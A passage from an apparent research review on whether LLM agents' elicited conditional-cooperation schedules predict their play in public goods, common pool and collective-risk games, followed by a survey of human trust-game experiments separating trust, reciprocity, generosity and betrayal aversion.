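The instructions were open to interpretation. In the common pool game, the strategies the models wrote for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". The task prompt also asked for an adaptive strategy and for a rule covering the first and last rounds, so the models might not have produced the conditional rules, or the defection in the final round, unprompted.

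In the 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o also wrote prisoner's dilemma strategies under cooperative and neutral instructions. With the basic prompt, neutral strategies earned 2.99 points a round against each other and cooperative ones earned 3.00, so GPT-4o seems to lean toward cooperation when the user doesn't specify an attitude. Against an aggressive opponent, cooperative strategies earned 0.26 points a round less than aggressive ones. After GPT-4o had criticized and rewritten its strategies, the cooperative ones earned 0.33 more.

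### Larger groups

Willis and colleagues ran the 2026 strategies in 20-round games with groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, mixing Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in different proportions. In the public goods game, total earnings for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. In the common pool game, Gemini's groups of 4 did well whatever the mix, but its groups of 64 reached only half of the possible range of earnings even when every strategy was Collective.

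They then simulated a population of 512 users who each choose a model and an instruction for their assistant. After each set of games, every user compares her earnings with another random user's and is more likely to copy that user's choice if the other earned more. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs. An efficiency of 0% means the lowest total earnings possible in the game, and 100% means the highest.

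| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective share, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective share, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Efficiency, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Efficiency, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them consist entirely of Collective players, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the population is Collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective, but practically no group of 64 will be.

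At least in the public goods game, larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute. Contributions are always doubled, so a player gets back 0.5 of each point she contributes in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. This probably explains some of the collapse, and separating it from the effect of group size itself would require holding the return constant. The simulation also assumes that people copy whoever earns more. Willis and colleagues present it as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

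### Why these policies don't separate reciprocity from strategic cooperation

Without added instructions, every model that Pal and colleagues tested in the standard repeated game used a conditional policy. This result doesn't show whether the models were repaying the other player or protecting their own later earnings, because both motives lead to much the same choices when more rounds remain.

Cooperation after mutual cooperation doesn't show whether a player is reciprocal or selfish. A reciprocal player cooperates because the other did, but a selfish player facing GRIM loses nothing by cooperating if w is one half or less, as calculated earlier. Pal and colleagues never set w above one half in the repeated game, so either type of player could have cooperated in every version. Retaliation is just as ambiguous, because a reciprocal player defects to punish, while a selfish one defects to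 avoid getting 0 again or to make exploiting her less attractive.

The one-shot game has no future rounds, but it also has no earlier moves to reciprocate. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time. A selfish player would do this, but so would a reciprocal player who expected the other to defect.

A known final round is more informative, because the other player has already cooperated and there is nothing left to gain from cooperating again. GPT-5 defected there, which fits strategic cooperation. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated, although they never did in the one-shot game, where defecting gains just as much. This is the best evidence of reciprocity in the paper, but it isn't strong. The one-shot prompt included a sentence stating that there would be no further interaction, but in the ten-round game the models had to infer this from the round number. They also had to answer with a single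 letter after a record of nine rounds of mutual cooperation, so they may have just continued the pattern. Adding the sentence about no further interaction to the round-ten prompt would be an easy check.

Models' explanations also leave it unclear whether they cooperate strategically or out of reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues found that models justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest, but those models had instructions to pursue selfish goals. Cooperation also fell sharply when partners changed from round to round. We would expect this from a strategic player, who can no longer count on the same partner's response, but a reciprocal player also has less reason to cooperate with someone who has never helped her.

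## Do elicited schedules predict what AI agents do in play?

To predict play from a schedule, a researcher also needs to know what the agent expects the others to do. Suppose all four players in a public goods game are copies of one model, so they share a schedule, and each expects the others to contribute whatever they averaged in the previous round. If the schedule is a straight line with intercept a and slope b, the average contribution c changes from round to round according to

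c(t + 1) = a + b × c(t),

except that it can't go below 0 or above 20. The intercept is what the agent would contribute if the others gave nothing.

The table shows three groups that start at 12 tokens. All three have a slope of 0.6.

| Intercept | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 4.8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
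| 9 | 12 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The players in all three groups are conditional cooperators whose schedules have the same slope, but contributions collapse in the first group, stay level in the second and reach the maximum in the third. A researcher who knows only the slope therefore can't say that rising contributions contradict the schedule.

Contributions settle where the schedule crosses the diagonal, the point where an agent would give exactly what the others give. For a straight line with intercept a and slope b, this is a/(1 − b), or 2.5 in the first group. The remaining gap shrinks to b times its size each round, so with a slope of 0.6, only about 1% of the original gap is left by round ten. A researcher can therefore test a schedule against the late rounds of a game without knowing how the game began.

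People in a group have different schedules, which violates the assumption of identical players. Copies of one model with the same prompt come much closer to meeting that assumption, so the test should work better for them, provided they expect the others to repeat their last contributions.

### Sloping schedules and rising contributions

Teo's working draft also reports ten-round games between the Qwen 2.5 models that answered the reset queries. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had slopes between 0.47 and 0.70 depending on the temperature, close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that the draft gives for human conditional cooperators. But in play, contributions by models of this size rose by an average of 0.145 tokens a round, whereas contributions in the human experiment Teo used for comparison fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the model can respond to what others give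 but doesn't update its response as the game goes on.

These figures are also compatible with agents adjusting to the others' contributions in every round. Teo reports the slopes and their standard errors but no intercepts, so we can't calculate where contributions should have settled, but we can estimate the intercept from where they ended. With neutral wording, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 8.0 tokens on average in the last round. If contributions had settled by then, slopes of 0.47 to 0.70 imply an intercept between 2.4 and 4.2. An agent that would give about 3 tokens to a group that gave nothing could therefore have adjusted to the others throughout and still ended up at 8.

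The same calculation gives a more demanding prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its slopes were between 0.25 and 0.34, and it contributed 15.6 tokens in the last round. For its schedule to predict that contribution, its intercept would have to be between 10 and 12, so it would give more than half its endowment to a group that gave nothing. Teo's queries included this case. If the answers were much lower than 10, this model's play does depart from its schedule.

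The rising trend also covers a wider set of agents than the schedules do. It averages over cooperative and competitive wordings of the game, and it includes base models, which continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The schedules apparently come from instruction-tuned models given neutral wording.

A level path also fits Teo's view that the models don't update. An agent that expects 12 tokens from the others in every round, whatever they give, will contribute the same amount each time. Games between copies can't distinguish this agent from one that updates, because the others' contributions hardly change. Asking the agents what they expect would help, and Teo wrote a prompt for a model to predict the others' next average contribution. The draft's results sections don't discuss the answers.

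Even with intercepts and beliefs, these schedules wouldn't isolate reciprocity. The prompt describes ten rounds with the same four participants and shows no earlier rounds, so the model seems to be choosing in round one with nine to come. It could therefore be cooperating strategically, which the one-shot table in Zurich ruled out.

Two of Teo's other tests give conflicting evidence on whether this motive matters. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it had a fixed length of ten rounds, so its contributions depend on the horizon, as a strategic player's would. But a strategic player should also stop contributing in a round it knows is the last. When the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature except one,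 and Teo treats the exception as noise.

The final-round test may be flawed. The draft's example prompt lists only two earlier rounds of a ten-round game, then presents the next round as the last. If the actual prompts also left out rounds, the model received conflicting information about whether the game was ending.

### The missing last round

A fairer comparison takes schedules and play from the same agents. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) did this in *Same Method, Different Task* with 540 agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. The agents played in groups of four that shared a stock of materials for eight periods. Each agent could withdraw 0 to 36 units per period. The stock then partly refilled, and it refilled more if the group had taken less than half of it. Afterwards, each agent stated how much it would withdraw if the others withdrew an average of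 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36 units.

The game had three versions. In the first, agents read in the prompt that withdrawals served that period's operations and did not carry over. In the second, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, added its withdrawals to it, lost 20 units a period and left the game permanently if the reserve ran out. In the third, agents read only the general story.

More than 90% of the 493 schedules sloped downwards, so these agents would take less when the others took more. This is closer to the opposite of conditional cooperation as usually defined, because the agents cooperate more when others cooperate less, though Downes and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of conditional cooperation in a withdrawal game. The main exception was Nova in the version with reserves, where 51% of schedules sloped downwards, 27% sloped upwards and the rest fitted no type.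 No agent submitted a schedule of always taking the maximum.

Yet many of them took far more at the end of the game. In the first version, Claude's agents withdrew 17.7 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game, and Llama's withdrew 9.2 more. Claude's agents withdrew an average of about 15 units per period, so the increase more than doubled their withdrawals. In the version with reserves, the increase was only 6.0 units for Claude's agents and indistinguishable from zero for Llama's.

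The schedules couldn't have shown this jump because they have an entry for each level of the others' withdrawals but none for the period. An agent whose policy is to hold back when others take a lot, but to take nearly everything in the last period, can fill in the table honestly and still appear to contradict it in play. This doesn't prove that these agents had such a policy, but it means their schedules and their play don't conflict.

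The schedules were better at predicting ordinary levels of withdrawal. For Nova's agents with reserves, the average schedule was nearly flat at 16 to 18 units. Among agents that survived this version, average withdrawals in play ranged from 16.0 to 17.7 units across the three models. But Nova's withdrawals rose by about 0.65 units a period, which a flat schedule doesn't predict. Part of that rise may be due to dropout, since the 19 Nova agents that dropped out had taken the least. Those agents also left no schedules, so comparing the schedules with everyone's play would mix two different sets of agents.

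More basically, Downes and colleagues point out that the game contained no real dilemma. The software granted every request in full, even when the stock was too small to cover it. The size of the stock never affected anyone's payoff, and the refill rule always restored at least 30 units, so the threatened collapse could not happen. An agent's withdrawals therefore made no difference to the others. The experiment was part of an argument that language models have nothing at stake in such games, and Downes and colleagues call its support for that argument suggestive.

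The flaw matters less for the comparison between schedules and play if the agents believed the description, but they may not have. Claude's groups ended with 30 units in stock while withdrawing about 60 a period, so an agent that could see the stock might have worked out that it would never run out.

A last-round change can matter much more in a game where the whole group can lose everything. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues used, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with a known probability. An equal split of the target averages 2 units per player per round.

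Groups of Qwen3-235B kept to the equal split for nine rounds, but almost every player contributed nothing in the tenth, so groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Every group would have succeeded if each player had repeated its ninth move. A schedule that correctly described the first nine rounds would have predicted success in nearly every game.

GPT-5 gained by defecting in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, but Qwen3 often hurt itself by skipping its last contribution. It did so as often when the group needed the contribution as when the others' equal shares were enough, so the round number seems to have triggered the defection, whatever the state of the game. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when a Qwen3 agent replaced one of the six.

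### Similar averages from different rules

An agent's schedule may be wrong even if it correctly predicts the agent's average contribution. An agent with an intercept of 4 and a slope of 0.6 settles at 10 tokens, and so does one with an intercept of 9 and a slope of 0.1, although the first responds much more strongly to what others contribute.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a case like this by comparing models with people. They repeated a large human experiment with a language-model agent in each participant's place, keeping the same connections and payoffs. Each player played the prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors at once, choosing one action for all of them. The 625 players on a lattice had four neighbors each on average, and the 604 players in an uneven network had between two and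 16.

They first tried nine models on the lattice and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to people's. The next table compares it with the human participants. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbors | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
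| Uneven network, same neighbors | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, new neighbors each round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, new neighbors each round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages differed by 4 to 9 percentage points. Cooperation also followed a similar course, falling in the early rounds and then leveling off. Some similarity is expected because of how the researchers chose the model. But individual agents usually varied much less than individual people.

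Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's own last action and the share of neighbors who had cooperated in the previous round. For people, this probability rose roughly linearly with the neighbors' cooperation. On the lattice with fixed neighbors, Llama 4's probabilities differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after the player had cooperated and 22 points after it had defected. After defecting, Llama 4, unlike people, became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbors cooperated.

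Random mistakes don't account for the difference. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the gap after cooperation shrank from 39 to 25 points but was still large.

These inferred rules are more trustworthy than most. After the first round, the prompts gave the model only the round number and the previous round's results, so the estimates don't combine responses to many different histories. The curves were also nearly the same across 20 repeated runs. But the estimates for rare situations rest on little data. With 29% cooperation, all four neighbors of a lattice player would cooperate less than 1% of the time if they chose independently, and a researcher might particularly want to know how an agent responds when they all do.

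The experiment did not elicit schedules, so it doesn't test them directly. But it suggests that researchers should compare a schedule with the agent's live choices at each level of the others' cooperation, because comparing only averages would hardly distinguish Llama 4 from a person.

### Giving less beside generous partners

In Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups, most models gave less when their partners gave more. The generous partner was Grok 4.20, which contributed about 35 of its 40 units when it played with copies of itself. When grouped with five Grok agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 16.1 units, Gemini 14.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 10.5, compared with an equal share of 20. Only Qwen3 contributed about as much as usual.

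This could be free riding, but it could also result from the target, because contributions help no one once a group has 120 units. Suppose five partners each give 4 units a round and the sixth player gives 2. The total grows by 22 a round and passes 120 in round six. If the sixth player then stops, that player has contributed 12 units instead of 20, despite giving 2 units every round until the group reached the target.

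The timing of the contributions separates the two explanations. Huynh and colleagues calculated how much of each model's shortfall, measured against 2 units a round, came after the group had reached the target. The share was 91% for Claude Haiku and 88% for Gemini, so these two mostly stopped contributing once the group no longer needed the money. For GPT-5.6 Luna it was 32%, so about two thirds of its shortfall arose while the group still needed money, which is free riding in the ordinary sense.

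The mixed groups leave some doubt about cause and effect, because the Grok agents could also react to the other models. The table gives the average total, out of 40 units, that each model contributed when grouped with five scripted partners, which always contributed the same amount and so couldn't react.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
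| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

If its partners give 4 units a round, a player who gives 2 a round until the group reaches its target contributes about 12 units in total. Gemini contributed close to that amount and gave nothing after the target was reached. GPT-5.6 Luna opened with 2 units in every game and added only 2.5 more on average over the other nine rounds. It evidently noticed within a few rounds that its partners would reach the target without its help.

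The first three rows are hump-shaped: these models gave most to partners who gave their share, and less to partners who gave either nothing or the maximum. That makes sense in a game with a target, since the target is out of reach when partners give nothing and safe when they give the maximum. A straight line through GPT-5.6 Luna's three totals would fall slightly and hide this pattern. A schedule for the ordinary public goods game would also be a poor basis for predicting these totals, because in that game a contributed token does the same good whatever the others give.

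### Sorting the mismatches by cause

The clearest mismatches arise when schedules leave out how many rounds remain. The last-period jump in withdrawals and Qwen3's final zeros both depend on when a choice occurs, which a schedule that lists only the others' behavior can't capture. A researcher can fix this by stating in each query the round number and how many rounds are left, but she then needs a separate schedule for each round, or at least for the first, a middle one and the last.

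Beliefs are harder to account for, because agents act on expectations that the experimenter doesn't see. In the scripted games, every model except Grok contributed 2 units in the first round of every game, when it could not yet tell which programs it faced. Some of what a model gave to partners who never contributed may therefore have been a reasonable attempt to find out whether they would. Huynh and colleagues therefore count separately what a model gave after earlier rounds had settled whether the group would reach the target. With partners who gave nothing, Gemini contributed 13.6 units before that point and 0.2 after it, while Qwen3 contributed 17.8 before and 12.1 after.

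No belief Qwen3 could hold about its partners would justify its 12.1 units. Arithmetic errors might explain some of them, because the prompt did not show the running total, so the model had to add up the contributions itself.

An agent's behavior can also depend on who it believes its partners are. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that telling models their neighbors were human substantially affected the models' behavior. A schedule elicited without that statement might fail to predict play in a game that includes it, even if the model answers consistently.

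Invented histories could also distort a schedule by basing its fitted slope mostly on situations that rarely arise in the game. An answer's weight in the slope grows with the square of its distance from the middle of the range. In Teo's schedules, the answers for averages of 0, 2, 18 and 20 tokens carry about three quarters of the weight, but copies of a model that end up giving 8 tokens each probably see such averages very rarely.

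A straight line may also fit these schedules poorly. At the lowest temperature, the standard error of the 32-billion-parameter model's slope is 0.15. That is larger than 220 independent answers between 0 and 20 could produce, so it presumably reflects how far the averages at the 11 levels lie from the line, which would typically be about 3 tokens. If the schedule bends that much, its slope near 8 tokens could be quite different from the overall slope of 0.55.

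An agent is actually inconsistent if it gives one answer to a reset query and makes a different choice when it reaches the same history in play. To show this, a researcher has to copy the history from a live game, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and find that the two answers differ more often than repeated answers to a single question do. None of these experiments made that comparison.

Grok's results show why it matters to repeat the games. With partners who always gave 2 units, it contributed 29.9 units per game on average, or about 3 a round. But in 24 of 50 games it gave 2 units in every round, and in another 24 it gave 4 in every round. Its first move was close to a coin toss between 2 and 4, and it usually repeated that move for the rest of the game. A schedule based only on the others' contributions would average the two patterns and describe neither, whereas one that included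 Grok's own previous move would predict most of its play.

Huynh and colleagues found a different kind of gap when they asked models which of two plans would earn more on average: giving 2 units every round and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. Giving earns more only when the risk of losing everything is above 50%. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the question was about earnings and the original prompt had no instruction to maximize them.

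In a later test, Huynh and colleagues reworded the prompt neutrally and added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 7.7 units when the risk was 10% and 20.1 when it was 90%, so much of its gap seems to have come from the lack of a stated goal. Claude Haiku and Gemini dropped to almost nothing when there was no risk, but still gave about 20 units when the risk was 10%. They may have ignored the size of the risk, or acted like a very cautious player who would rather give up half her money than accept a one in ten chance of losing all of it.

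## How do experiments with people separate trust from reciprocity?

People can also make the same choice in the trust game for different reasons. Experimenters try to separate these reasons by adding control games, each meant to remove one of them.

### What the 1995 experiment left open

Berg and colleagues ran the investment game with 32 pairs of undergraduates in Minnesota. Thirty of the 32 senders passed some money, and five passed all $10. Of the 28 receivers whose sender passed more than $1, twelve returned nothing or $1, and about as many returned more than the sender had passed. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who passed $10 got back $10.20.

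Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behavior and that senders take it into account when they trust a stranger. Reputation can't explain the transfers, because each pair played once and not even the experimenters could find out who had chosen what. But people can be generous to strangers even when they act anonymously, so the amounts don't show how much money they would have passed or returned out of generosity alone.

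Another 28 pairs read a summary of the first group's decisions before playing. Senders passed $5.36 on average, about the same as before, but receivers returned $6.46, so the average sender gained $1.10 instead of losing $0.50. The evidence that returns rose is weak (p = 0.1). Even if returns did rise, the receivers may have been following what looked like the custom rather than repaying the sender.

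### A receiver who only wants equal payoffs

Suppose a receiver has no interest in repaying kindness and just wants both players to finish with the same amount.

| Sender passes | Sender has left | Receiver then has | Receiver returns | Both finish with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| $2 | $8 | $16 | $4 | $12 |
| $5 | $5 | $25 | $10 | $15 |
| $10 | $0 | $40 | $20 | $20 |

If the sender passes s, the receiver equalizes their payoffs by choosing r so that 10 − s + r = 10 + 3s − r, which gives r = 2s. He returns $10 when the sender passes $5, and he would hand over the same $10 if a computer had given the sender $5 and him $25. An observer who saw only the first case would probably take the $10 for generous repayment. A receiver who returns money only to repay the sender would keep everything in the computer case, because the sender has done nothing for him.

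Some people do return exactly this amount. In Cox's 2004 experiment, 13 receivers got the full $30, and three of them returned $20.

### Cox's three arms

Cox compared the trust game with two control games.

| Arm | What happens | What the players lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | The ordinary trust game | Nothing |
| B | The sender passes money, which the experimenter triples, and the receiver has no decision to make | The prospect of a return |
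| C | The experimenter sets both players' holdings, and the receiver decides how much to hand over | The sender's choice |

Cox gave each pair in arm C the same amounts that a pair in arm A, the trust game, held after the sender's decision. If a sender passed $5, one pair in arm C started with $5 and $25. He didn't tell the arm C participants where these amounts came from, because they might have felt they should repay somebody else's kindness.

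The average amount sent in arm A minus the average sent in arm B measures how much the prospect of a return adds to sending. The average amount returned in arm A minus the average returned in arm C measures the receivers' response to the sender's act. This second difference is zero for the receiver who wants equal payoffs, because he returns 2s in both arms.

We can apply the same subtraction to the senders from the start of this report who each passed $5. Anna expects a profitable return, so she would pass nothing in arm B. Bea expects nothing back and would still pass $5. Carla passes money because she likes the gamble, which arm B doesn't offer, so she would also pass nothing. Arm B therefore separates Anna from Bea but not from Carla. Dora's plan needs later rounds, so it could not work in Cox's experiment, where participants played only once.

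Cox ran the experiment at the University of Arizona with 32 pairs in arm A, 30 in arm B and 32 in arm C. Nobody took part in more than one arm. The ranges in the last column follow from the standard deviations he reports.

| | Trust game | Control | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent (A and B) | $5.97 | $3.63 | $2.34 | $0.40 to $4.30 |
| Average returned (A and C) | $4.94 | $2.06 | $2.88 | $0.20 to $5.60 |

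Senders in arm B passed about 61% as much as senders in the trust game, although they could get nothing back. Counting every dollar sent in the trust game as trust would therefore overstate trust considerably. Much of the difference came from people who sent everything, which 13 of 32 senders did in the trust game and four of 30 did in arm B.

The evidence for reciprocity is weaker than the evidence for trust. All three of Cox's statistical tests found a difference in sending (p = 0.010 each). For returns, the comparison of averages gave p = 0.018, but the other two tests gave 0.061 and 0.219. The difference in returns is clearest after large transfers. Of the 13 receivers whose sender had passed $10, five returned at least $10, while one of their 13 counterparts in arm C did.

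### Repeating the experiment

*Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) repeated the three arms online with endowments of $1 instead of $10. Senders passed an average of 62 cents in the trust game and 36 cents in arm B, much as Cox found. Receivers returned 63 cents in the trust game and 54 cents in arm C, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.239). Drucker and colleagues also confirmed only the result on trust.

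Receivers in Mayo and colleagues' trust game returned 34% of what they received, more than the roughly 28% in Cox's Arizona experiment. The difference was larger in arm C, where people handed over 29% of the corresponding amount, against about 12% in Arizona. Online participants seem to have been more willing to share with someone who had done nothing for them, perhaps because it cost them cents rather than dollars. This left less of what receivers returned to be explained by reciprocity.

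The experiment was also too small to rule out reciprocity. The standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 29 cents either way on the 9-cent difference, and Cox's $2.88 would correspond to 29 cents at these stakes, so the result is compatible with no reciprocity and with as much as Cox found. About half of the people who started dropped out, although Mayo and colleagues found no sign that this explains the missing effect.

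Other versions of the design have produced mixed results. Cox and Deck used a trust game with only two choices per player and, according to EconPort, found trust but no reciprocity. They attributed the difference from other trust games to whether the experimenter could link choices to people, not to the amount of money involved. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2016), in *Trust and reciprocity*, found reciprocity when they compared receivers who faced the same initial inequality. They could make this comparison because they asked receivers to respond to each possible amount, but this method can itself affect what receivers return.

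### Does it matter that the sender had a choice?

In some theories of social preferences, players care only about how the payoffs are distributed, while in others, how much they value a distribution also depends on what the other player intended. *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games* (McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 2003) tested these two kinds of theory against each other using two versions of a simple trust game. In one version, the first mover could take a safe outcome or trust the second mover. In the other, the rules forced the first mover to "trust". The second mover faced the same options and payoffs in both versions, so a theory based only on outcomes predicts the same choices.

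Second movers cooperated more when the first mover had chosen to trust them, and McCabe and colleagues concluded that intentions matter. *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* reports a similar difference from another experiment, in which 21 of 33 second movers (64%) cooperated in the trust game, but only eight of 24 (33%) did so in a control game without a first move. With so few people, the true difference could be from about 5 to 55 percentage points.

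Cox also reviews an experiment on social dilemmas by Bolton and colleagues in which second players responded in much the same way whether or not the first player had a real choice. Overall, the evidence suggests that some people reward a voluntary act of trust, but the effect is not large or regular enough for experimenters to assume it.

Even where reciprocity appears, gratitude may not be the motive. A sender who chose to pass money presumably hoped to get some back, and the receiver may return it to avoid disappointing her. Forcing the sender's move or removing it eliminates both her kindness and her hope of a return, so neither control can separate gratitude from the wish not to disappoint.

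### Risk and betrayal

Sending money is a gamble as well as an act of trust. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, compared a trust game with a matching gamble and measured people's attitudes to risk separately. Those attitudes predicted how much people put into the gamble but not how much they sent to another person. If this holds generally, few senders are like Carla.

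Ashraf and colleagues ran a trust game with students in Russia, South Africa and the United States and found no clear link between caution about risk and the amount sent either. They offered each student six choices between a sure amount and an even chance of winning 300 units or nothing, and counted how often the student took the sure amount. Each additional cautious choice was associated with sending 1.4 fewer units out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But the estimate is so imprecise that the most cautious students might have sent 20 units less than the least cautious, so the result does not show that risk is irrelevant.

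A sender may also dislike being cheated more than she dislikes losing the same sum by bad luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured this by giving the first player a choice between a safe $10 for each player and a risky option. The risky option paid either $15 to each player or $8 to the first and $22 to the second. The second player decided which in the trust game, while a draw from an urn decided in a control game with the same payoffs.

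The experimenters asked each first player for the lowest probability of the good outcome at which she would take the risk. They had fixed the actual probability in advance, except in the trust game, where they calculated it from the second players' choices. If the actual probability was at least as high as her stated minimum, she faced the risky option. Otherwise, she got $10. She couldn't influence the probability, so she had no reason to misstate her minimum.

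Someone who cares only about her average earnings is indifferent when

10 = 15p + 8(1 − p),

which gives p = 2/7, or about 0.29. This was also the median answer when the urn decided. When a person decided, the median was 0.50. The average answers were 0.32 and 0.54, and the difference between the games is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01).

We can express the gap in dollars. A player would state a minimum of 0.50 if the bad outcome were worth $5 to her instead of $8, since $10 is halfway between $5 and $15. By this rough measure, the median player disliked the prospect of betrayal about as much as losing another $3.

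Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control or of having to judge a stranger. They favor aversion to betrayal partly because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had taken a high wage and then shirked. That shows people get angry when someone betrays their trust, but not that they anticipate this anger when deciding whether to trust.

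Betrayal aversion could shrink the difference between Cox's arms A and B, because a receiver can betray the sender only in arm A. The $2.34 difference is therefore the amount that hope of a return adds minus any amount that fear of betrayal takes away. One of Cox's referees raised nearly the same point, with the example of a sender who would give $5 in arm B but less in the trust game, to avoid feeling betrayed. Cox replied that this would make his test conservative, and he still found trust.

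### Measuring expectations and generosity in the same people

Ashraf and colleagues had the same 359 students play several games, so they could compare each student's trust with their generosity. The students divided 100 units with a recipient, then did so again with the recipient's share tripled, as in arm B. They also played the trust game, and senders stated how much they expected back. Receivers started with nothing, whereas in Cox's version both players started with $10.

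Only 36% of the students who sent money expected to make a profit, while 26% expected to break even and 38% expected to lose. Most senders therefore had some reason besides profit, but expectations still strongly predicted the amounts sent. Background characteristics and attitudes to risk and trust explained 15% of the variation in those amounts. Adding expectations raised this to 58%, adding generosity in the tripled game instead raised it to 31%, and adding both raised it to 62%.

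The results for receivers support the warning about equal payoffs. In this version, a receiver who only wants equal payoffs returns nothing if the sender passes 25 units or less, a third of what he receives if she passes 50, and half if she passes 100. The share he returns rises steeply even though he isn't reciprocating. The share the students returned also rose, by about 15 percentage points between the smallest and largest transfers. The rise almost vanished when Ashraf and colleagues controlled for how each student had divided the money in the ordinary giving game.

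They conclude that reciprocity plays a comparatively small part in what receivers return. This may understate its role, because they assumed that everyone aims for a fixed division of the money, which was true of only 53% of the students. Also, students who had split the money equally in the giving game returned more after small transfers than an equal split requires. If a sender passes 20 units, she has 80 left and the receiver has 60, so a receiver who returns anything is giving money to someone richer than himself, and repaying a favor is one of the more natural reasons to do that.

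### Do expectations cause trust?

A correlation between how much people expect back and how much they send doesn't show that the expectation causes the sending. Someone who has decided to send a lot may persuade herself that she will get a lot back. Generosity could also raise both, if generous people send more and assume that receivers will return as much as they themselves would.

Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, dealt with this by changing the amounts that receivers sent back and telling the senders about the change. The experimenters chose the change, so it can't have come from a sender's personality or her wish to justify a decision. If senders who learn of an upward change both expect more and send more, the extra sending should be an effect of the expectation. To use invented numbers, if the news raises the average expected return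 by 10 units and the average amount sent by 4, each extra unit of expected return causes senders to send an extra 0.4 units. The experiment found a significant effect of this kind.

The calculation assumes that the news affects senders only by changing what they expect. It would fail if, for example, knowing that the experimenter would make up for a stingy receiver made a sender feel freer to send money, regardless of the final amount she expected.

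### Do the motives add up?

Cox's subtraction treats the amount sent in the trust game as a generous part, which also appears in arm B, plus a trusting part. The limit on how much a person can send is enough to make this split wrong. Suppose two senders can each pass at most $10 and are sure that the receiver will return twice what they pass. The selfish one passes $10 in the trust game and nothing in arm B. The generous one passes $10 in the trust game and $6 in arm B. Subtraction gives $10 of trust for the selfish sender and $4 for the generous one, although they hold the same belief and pass the same amount in the trust game.

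The data from Ashraf and colleagues also count against simple addition. If generosity carried over in full, a student who gave 10 units more than another in the tripled game would send 10 units more in the trust game, given the same expectations. The estimated difference is only about 4 units, though random variation in people's choices would also lower it, so this isn't conclusive. However, 24 of the 168 senders in the analysis sent less in the trust game than they gave away in the tripled game, so subtracting one amount from the other would give them negative trust scores. Some of them may have feared betrayal, which isn't possible in the tripled game.

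Generosity and expectations can also affect each other. A generous sender who expects a large return also expects the receiver to keep less, so each dollar she sends benefits him less than in arm B but also costs her less. Whether she sends more or less than the sum of what each motive would lead her to send separately depends on how she weighs these two effects, and the averages from the three arms don't measure that.

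### Does each control change only one thing?

Arm B is meant to remove only the prospect of a return, but it also turns an exchange into something like charity. Another of Cox's referees objected that people may apply different fairness norms to the three games, using a rule of thumb for each instead of one set of preferences. Someone might think "give a little to the person with no say" in arm B and "meet them halfway" in the trust game. The difference between those two games would then reflect the change of rule as well as any belief about the receiver. Cox left this question to later researchers.

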